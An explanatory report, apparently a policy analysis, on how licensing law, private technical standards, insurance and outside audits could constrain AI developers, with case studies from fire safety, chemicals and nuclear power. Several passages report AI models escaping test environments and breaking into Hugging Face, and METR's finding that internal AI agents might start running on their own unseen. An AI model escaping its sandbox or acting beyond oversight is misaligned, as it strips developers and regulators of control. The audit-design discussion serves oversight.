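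A win would be far more disruptive than an order against chatbots that invent licence numbers. OpenAI can train a model not to call itself a lawyer, but it would struggle to stop ChatGPT from discussing users' own legal problems without making it much less useful. A win could also hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer and would often get no advice without ChatGPT.

### Bans on AI therapy

Some legislatures have passed new laws rather than rely on old statutes. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

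In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a law two months earlier that bars companies from programming their AI to provide professional mental health care or claiming that it can.

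Under these laws, officials do not have to argue about whether a machine can "practise" anything. The laws are less clear about general chatbots. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a company that sells an "AI therapist" is plainly covered, but it is uncertain whether the law bars ChatGPT from comforting an anxious user. Many people use general chatbots this way, so a ban that reached only products sold as therapy would miss most of them.

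A 2026 Delaware law bars any "nonhuman entity" from calling itself a doctor or nurse, holding a medical licence or practising medicine, according to Cooley. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills that would instead license AI medical services.

### Rules for the professionals who use AI

Professional bodies can also influence AI companies through the companies' customers. A doctor or lawyer who uses an AI tool remains responsible for the work, so her professional body can set conditions on using the tool, and the tool's maker then has an incentive to meet them.

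The best-known example is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. It tells lawyers to understand a tool's limits and check its output as closely as the task demands. If a tool learns from what users enter, a lawyer must get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into it, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she spent, even if the job would have taken longer without AI.

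The confidentiality rule should affect vendors most, because law firms would rather buy a tool that does not learn from their clients' secrets than ask every client for permission. Vendors of legal AI now promise not to train on client data, but there is little evidence that the ABA's opinion caused this. OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in March 2023 and made the same promise for ChatGPT Enterprise that August, almost a year before the opinion. Banks and hospitals wanted confidentiality too, so lawyers' duties, which long predate the opinion, were probably one of several reasons.

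Vendors have also changed their terms without changing the product. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. When news spread that ChatGPT would no longer give such advice, an OpenAI health researcher said the rule was not new and the model's behaviour had not changed. Such a term mainly gives the company something to cite if a user sues.

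Medicine is at an earlier stage. Cooley reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards formed a group in May 2026 to write model guidelines for boards on AI tools. Boards that adopted the guidelines could use their ordinary complaints process to discipline a doctor who relied on an unsuitable tool. That would give doctors a reason to ask the vendor for evidence that a tool is suitable, and a large hospital system might get it.

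### Patients or incomes?

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wrote a template for several of the bills to license AI, told the Associated Press that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from doctors and other health workers who fear for their incomes. The institute's founder also co-founded Palantir, an AI software company, so the institute has interests of its own. Meier's suspicion is still reasonable, because North Carolina's dentists used their licensing board to drive out competitors who whitened teeth for less. And all 11 signers of the Utah letter were doctors or physician assistants, whose work includes renewing prescriptions.

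Self-interest does not make an argument wrong, though, and the accusation fits some of these cases better than others. It fits Pennsylvania's suit worst, because a psychiatrist loses very little business to Emilie and no patient gains from a fake licence number. The Utah board asked for a suspension "pending further discussion" and offered to help find safe uses of AI, which falls well short of demanding that only doctors ever renew prescriptions. Its complaint about being left out probably came from both wounded pride and concern for patients.

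The therapy bans are harder to defend because they apply however good the product is. In a 2025 randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, users' depression and anxiety improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, which would have been a harder test, but many people have no therapist. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates in a briefing on Legion that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. A total ban protects such people from bad chatbots but also prevents them from using good ones.

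Utah's staged approach handles this better in principle, because a company can gain more freedom by showing that its product works. The approach would be more trustworthy if the state published results before each stage began and the board could delay a stage on stated safety grounds. An outside supervisor could then overrule a delay that only protected doctors' fees. The Supreme Court called for similar supervision when it ruled against the dentists.

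### Work that nobody needs a licence for

Laws against unlicensed practice apply to what a product does for a patient or client. Training a model is not practicing medicine or law, so licensing boards have no grounds to object to it, however dangerous the model may be. They also could not have intervened in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, because the models were not treating or advising anyone.

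Licensing law also fails to cover the worst misuse. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, its answers would not be the practice of medicine, and it could give them without claiming a professional title. A medical board therefore has no reason to ask about that danger, though SB 53 and the EU AI Act at least require the largest developers to assess it.

Even if licensing boards won every case, developers would not have to change their underlying models. Pennsylvania wants Character.AI to stop its characters from posing as doctors, which the company could do by filtering what they write. If a court barred ChatGPT from giving medical advice in every state, OpenAI would lose some revenue but could still use the rest to train its next model.

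Legislators could extend the method to a new kind of work by requiring a registered person to certify every frontier model before release. A regulator could then ask a court to stop an uncertified release without waiting for the model to injure someone, just as Pennsylvania's board can ask a court to stop an unlicensed doctor.

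## When do technical standards bind a company?

For now, anyone certifying a frontier model can check it only against the developer's own safety framework. In other industries, private bodies have long set technical standards, and manufacturers often follow these standards as closely as they follow the law, even though the bodies cannot fine anyone.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organisation, writes the National Electrical Code, which has no legal force of its own. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court explained why a manufacturer could not ignore it. Many state and local governments copied the code into law almost unchanged. Many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not meet it. Testing laboratories normally would not approve a product that broke the code, and many contractors and distributors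 would not handle such a product.

Negligence lawsuits also push companies to follow standards. The plaintiff has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and a published standard is useful evidence of what reasonable companies do. Following the standard helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In 1928 two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radios would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied them. A federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The court's rule is stricter than the malpractice rule Sharma proposes for AI engineers, which would protect anyone who followed accepted practice.

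Companies have a strong incentive to influence a standard that matters this much. *Allied Tube* began when a maker of plastic electrical conduit wanted the code to allow its product. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the fire association and vote against the change at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by four votes. The court held that antitrust law applied to this sort of vote-packing.

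### How Underwriters Laboratories became hard to avoid

In the 1890s fire insurers were paying for fires started by electrical equipment, but they had no reliable way to tell safe equipment from dangerous. William Henry Merrill, a young engineer, had inspected many of the untried installations at Chicago's World's Fair in 1893, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. With insurers' backing, he then opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL Research Institutes' *129 Years* values the laboratory's equipment at $350 and dates his first test report to 24 March 1894.

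A test report does little for a shopper or building inspector who never reads it, so UL introduced a label for approved products. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* dates the label to 1906 and links it to a fire that killed more than 600 people three years earlier.

*Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill explained the system. UL tested a sample, and a council of 22 experts decided whether to approve it. Inspectors then visited the factory, every day if necessary, and allowed the label only on goods that matched the sample. In some industries UL also collected products after months or years of use and tested them again. By then its inspectors were working at about 1,000 factories, and manufacturers had used about 40 million labels in the previous year, up from a few thousand when the scheme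 began.

Merrill was promoting his own organisation, but the labels suggest that manufacturers had come to need it. An insurer could charge more for a building full of unlabelled equipment, and a city inspector could accept the label instead of running his own tests. As more manufacturers used the label, the rest had more trouble selling their products. Careful manufacturers also gained, because a rival could no longer undercut them with shoddy goods that looked the same.

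Governments later backed such standards with their own rules. Federal workplace rules now require employers to use approved versions of much electrical equipment, and UL is one of several laboratories that can approve it. Regulators can also back a new standard quickly. After hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, UL wrote a standard for their electrical systems within months. In February 2016 the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned sellers that it would regard boards that did not meet the standard as defective.

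Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had two advantages that testers of frontier AI would lack. Engineers knew what started electrical fires, so they could test for it. And a light switch stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight. Merrill thought it a "fallacy" to judge a factory's whole output from one sample, and the same objection applies to judging a model from a test done before its latest changes.

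### A standard without sanctions

An unenforced standard can make a careless company look careful. The best evidence for this comes from the American chemical industry.

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds them only in industries that citizens and officials distrust.

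Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required a company to keep reducing its waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

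King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used companies' reports to the federal government on releases of toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of those companies took part in the programme. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

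Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. In one of their models, members improved more slowly. Membership had no detectable effect in another model, which allowed for lasting differences between companies.

Few companies joined or left during the study period, which made any effect hard to detect, and the data on each plant's production were poor. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to improve on the study with 2,735 plants and data up to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, a difference in pollution between members and non-members could reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the effect of the programme. The researchers therefore used facts about a company's other plants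 to predict whether it would join, since those facts should not affect pollution at the plant in question.

Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, fell by 11.8% a year among the association's members and 2.6% among non-members. The members' advantage disappeared when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants. In some versions of their analysis, membership raised this pollution by 7 to 9%, enough to cancel about a year's normal progress.

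The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. In a 2013 paper, the same two economists found that it had made accidents considerably less likely at members' plants. An explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas much of the harm from slow pollution falls on neighbours, so companies had more reason to follow the advice on accidents. AI developers might likewise follow a voluntary standard against theft of their models more faithfully than one against misuse by their customers.

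The chemical industry replied to King and Lenox that the programme had changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes it as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. Neither study covers the period after those reforms, so they cannot show whether outside checks fixed the problem.

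### Why the nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team spends around two weeks watching how people work. INPO then grades the plant and privately tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer uses the grades when setting premiums.

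Operators accept this partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also have a direct financial stake in each other's safety, because under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

They also have a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO complained to the owner for years without much effect. The commission closed the plant in March 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant was no longer earning money, which made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore. INPO wrote to the owner's directors the following winter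 to criticise the company's management, and its president and chairman soon left.

INPO has had failures too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's visits nor the commission's inspectors had caught the damage in time. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much it contributed to the industry's improvement.

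Frontier developers share a reputation to some extent, but they differ from the nuclear operators of 1979, which were mostly regional monopolies and could lend each other engineers without losing a customer. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them work for two weeks. They also have no shared liability for each other's accidents.

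### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI.

To get a certificate, a company must decide which of its activities the system covers, assess their risks and their effects on people, and choose measures to deal with them. The standard lists 38 possible measures, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certifier checks the paperwork, then interviews staff and looks at records to see whether the company does what it has written down. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

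The certificate therefore shows a customer that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and follows a procedure, but not that any model is safe. The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or require it to pass any test, and the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, an American audit firm. Eighteen months later it disclosed that Claude had escaped during testing. The certifier could have done its job properly without preventing this, because that job was to examine Anthropic's procedures, not to try to break out of its test environment.

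Like Responsible Care, ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how companies should manage a problem but not what results they must achieve. But with ISO/IEC 42001, an outsider checks whether companies comply. That check should catch a company that ignores its written procedures, but not one that follows procedures that don't work.

### Europe's standards committee

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, mainly its rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Once the Commission has accepted the finished standards, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the act.

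The standards were originally due in April 2025, but the first to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only at the end of October. By then, CEN and CENELEC had agreed to emergency measures, including skipping the final vote on some late drafts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the standards they rely on were not ready.

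Companies are heavily represented on that committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of its 143 members came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. Members have to commit a great deal of time over several years, which is easier for Microsoft than for a consumer group. The Commission helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment, and EU law gives them a place in the discussions, but the national standards bodies cast the votes.

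Experts from companies often know the technology best, and a committee without them might write rules that nobody could follow. But they may prefer requirements their employers already meet. The steel companies in *Allied Tube* had to bring in outsiders to win their vote, but company experts who hold a majority on a committee would not need to.

JTC 21's work will do little to bind frontier developers for now, because the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, not on the general-purpose models underneath them.

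### The EU code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU has a code of practice instead. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on the three drafts issued between November 2024 and March 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaigners complained that this gave developers privileged access. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

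The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. It asks a developer to adopt a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Under the chapter, tests must also measure what they are meant to measure, and their results must be reproducible and hold outside the laboratory, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on AI testing.

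Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Meta still has to satisfy the Commission in some other way, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code may face more requests for information. This makes the code much stronger than Responsible Care, because a chemical company that stayed out of that programme did not have to explain its decision to anyone.

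### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, wrote it and wants standards, audits and insurance to reinforce each other as they did in fire safety. Its requirements cover matters such as security, reliability, leaks of customers' data and harmful output. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it involves technical tests of the product as well as a review of the company's procedures.

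The start-up has partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which oversees SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant examines how well a technology supplier protects its customers' data. Many large companies will not buy software without a SOC 2 report. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the two organisations now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, with new tests of the agent every quarter. Avani Desai calls the arrangement promising, but she runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work.

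If buyers start to treat AIUC-1 as part of SOC 2, suppliers of AI agents may find the standard as hard to avoid as switch makers found the UL label. The quarterly tests also partly address Merrill's objection to testing one sample. But most of the pressure would fall on companies that build agents for business customers. A frontier developer that sells agents could get them certified while training a far more dangerous model that no customer had yet seen.

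| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU code's safety chapter | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | Severe risks from the most powerful models | An AI agent and the company behind it |
| Who checks | An outside certifier, every year | The AI Office | An auditor, with technical tests every quarter |
| What a company risks by ignoring it | Customers who ask for the certificate | Having to prove in another way that it obeys the AI Act | Customers who ask for the certificate, and perhaps some insurance |

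### Can insurers do for AI what they did for fire?

Insurers made UL's label valuable because they expected to pay for the fires. In its first public share-offering document, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes an amended version of 10 November, which repeated the point about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". Anthropic also said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic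 AI-related incident'* (2026).

Companies list even remote risks in these documents, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about insurance, because insurers do have trouble setting a price.

Suppose an AI accident could cause $100 billion of damage. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the insurer needs an annual premium of at least $100 million. If the chance is 1 in 100, the insurer needs at least $1 billion. Fire insurers could choose between such estimates by counting past fires, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. Even for ordinary hacking, insurance pricing "rests on historical claims data", according to Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon, in remarks reported by Insurance Times. A flaw in one widely used model could also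 hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas fires in different towns are mostly independent.

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. An insurer that won't pay for losses caused by AI has no reason to require safeguards against them, so each exclusion removes someone who might have insisted on a standard.

The largest developers may not need insurers' approval. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), but the company still filed to sell shares to the public. A disaster that cost more than a company was worth would bankrupt it even if it had bought a few billion dollars of cover, so the company has little reason to pay for more.

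CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a public backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. It also proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against auditable standards. A public backstop alone could make matters worse, since developers would keep the profits from a risky model while taxpayers covered part of the damage. The backstop would be much more useful if developers had to meet a standard to qualify and all had to contribute after any one of them had an accident. Developers would then have some of the same reasons to watch each other that nuclear operators have.

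Without such a law, insurers are likely to influence AI mostly where losses are frequent and affordable, such as when a customer-service agent promises refunds it should not. That could make everyday products safer, but it would put little pressure on developers to prevent a catastrophe.

### Is it too early for binding standards?

The main argument for waiting to make standards binding is that nobody can yet measure what they would have to regulate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the EU. Its guide covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks a model's answers. The guide leaves out tests of how well agents perform long tasks, how easily users can defeat a model's safeguards, how a model tends to behave, and how much it helps a person do something they could not do before. It refers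 readers elsewhere for some of these, and the network may cover them later.

Those omissions matter because frontier developers' most important safety claims depend on such tests. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, concerns how much a model helps someone with basic training. Even the simpler tests are easy to get wrong. The guide warns that a poorly chosen prompt can make a model look less capable than it is, and that a model may score too well because its training data included the questions.

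A binding standard based on immature tests could do harm. Developers would train their models to pass the tests, and a company whose model later hurt someone could tell the court that it had met the official standard. The standard might also be out of date before a committee like JTC 21 had finished it.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators can act before good tests exist. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, and letting developers work out how to comply while regulators and outside experts watch them closely. The rules would become more specific as knowledge improved. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but do not have the public's interests at heart, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than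 they can write detailed rules.

This is a sensible order, but it depends heavily on close oversight. Responsible Care also began with broad principles and let companies choose their own methods, and it did not reduce their pollution. The AI Office's staff shortage is therefore a more serious problem for the EU's approach than the vagueness of its code. Schuett and colleagues themselves call for regulators to urgently build capacity.

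Some specific rules could come sooner, because some safety measures don't depend on testing what a model can do. The first standard UL published, in 1903, covered only tin-clad fire doors. A first binding standard for frontier AI could be just as narrow, covering only the computers on which developers test their models. It could require developers to cut those computers off from the internet by default, record every connection and stop the test if a model gets out. An inspector could check this without knowing whether the model was safe, and these rules might have prevented the escapes of July 2026.

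## Can auditors check a developer's safety claims, and who checks the auditors?

Frontier developers already let a few outside evaluators test their models, mostly on terms the developers negotiate in private. An audit should be stricter, and people who cannot see the evidence themselves should be able to rely on it. They can do so only if the auditor sees enough of the evidence and can report bad news without being punished for it.

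### What an AI auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed audit design so far. Some of its more than 40 contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR. The design covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

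Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models and their safeguards, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. A test of one model can mislead, because a developer might guard its public service well but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards, and an auditor who tested only the public service would miss that danger. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company has not mentioned, because some of its computing power will be unaccounted for.

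This takes much more access than an ordinary customer has. The auditor may need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, to see what it would do for someone who got past them. She also needs internal risk assessments, incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. To prevent leaks, she could work on the company's premises or on a laptop the company monitors, and several auditors could each see only part of the most sensitive material. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

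Developers change their models often, so an audit can be out of date within days. The audit report would therefore name the model version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse if either changed materially.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. A higher level means the auditor is more confident in the findings, even if those findings are that the company is reckless.

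| | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What she can detect | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Versions of one system, through an API, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides |
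| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, records of decisions and computing use, staff from several departments | Sloppy safety work, cherry-picked results, broken policies in the areas she samples | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its internal workings, and any process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
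| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The difference between the first two levels would matter in the lawyer's example, where a company claimed to block 99% of attacks but left out tests with unwelcome results. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so she might well accept the figure. At AAL-2, she would repeat a sample of the company's tests and look at the logs, and would have a good chance of finding the omitted tests.

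Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment in tools that do not yet exist. AAL-4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

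The near-term goal of AAL-2 is seriously limited because the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her, so a developer that behaved as Volkswagen did could pass. Cost is a weak excuse for stopping at AAL-2, since even several million dollars a year is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

### What the companies want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the companies' view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It accepts that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology. But it says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work.

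The Frontier Model Forum has practical objections to repeating all of a developer's tests. Doing so would take a lot of time and computing power and could expose trade secrets, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. But the forum concedes that repeating tests often reveals problems, such as a biased scoring method or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

It disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about who controls the assessment. In the forum's account, developers bring in assessors when they think it most useful, and decide how deep the assessment goes. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor choose the methods and widen the inquiry after finding something worrying. The companies are right that their staff know the models best, but a company that chooses the question can limit even an honest assessor to accurate findings about something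 unimportant.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn with much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although it could use Anthropic's models for free.

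METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company has safeguards ready. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

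The uncertainty was large even with this access. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3.

Access mattered more when METR compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly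 two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in its amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have hastened that admission, though Anthropic could have been planning it anyway.

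METR had also caught a smaller error in an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no" and that the survey was too small to support much of a conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of later evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

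Readers of the November assessment cannot check it in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, but no other expert outside the company can examine it.

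METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have mistaken the published evidence for all the evidence.

Anthropic declined to give an unredacted copy of the report to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. Byrne's letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asked for a confidential copy within a week. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that it did not justify withholding them from a committee that would keep them private. Brundage and colleagues would likewise send the full report to a company's directors and, in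 some cases, to regulators. A regulator could judge the technical evidence better than a committee of politicians, but Britain has no regulator with that job.

METR's work resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and depth, but it dealt mainly with one question rather than Anthropic's safety practices as a whole. METR worked more broadly for its first Frontier Risk Report, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its conclusions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without any human knowing.

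### Why a proof is easier to check

Outside experts reached much firmer verdicts that autumn on two mathematical results. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

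On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American lattice-based standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new codes.

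Computers had already checked the proofs in both cases. A computer can check a proof if every step is written in a formal language such as Lean, which Anthropic used. A small program then accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the program accepts the last line, the theorem is true, regardless of who wrote the proof or what they hoped to gain from it.

The experts therefore did not have to trust the companies. They still had to decide whether the formal statement meant what the company said it meant, who deserved credit, and what followed in practice. The cryptographers were least certain about the practical consequences, because a bank would need to know how much better an attack will be in five years, and nobody can prove that with a theorem.

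A developer's claim that its safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons has no formal statement. To write one, someone would first have to define how much help counts, and for whom. The claim also covers every attempt anyone might make, while an auditor can try only some of them.

If an auditor tries 3,000 attacks and all of them fail, she can be 95% confident that attacks like hers succeed less than about once in 1,000 tries. This limit comes from a standard statistical rule, which divides three by the number of attempts. If users made a million such attempts, up to 1,000 might still succeed. The estimate also assumes that real attackers resemble the auditor, but they will search for a method she did not think of.

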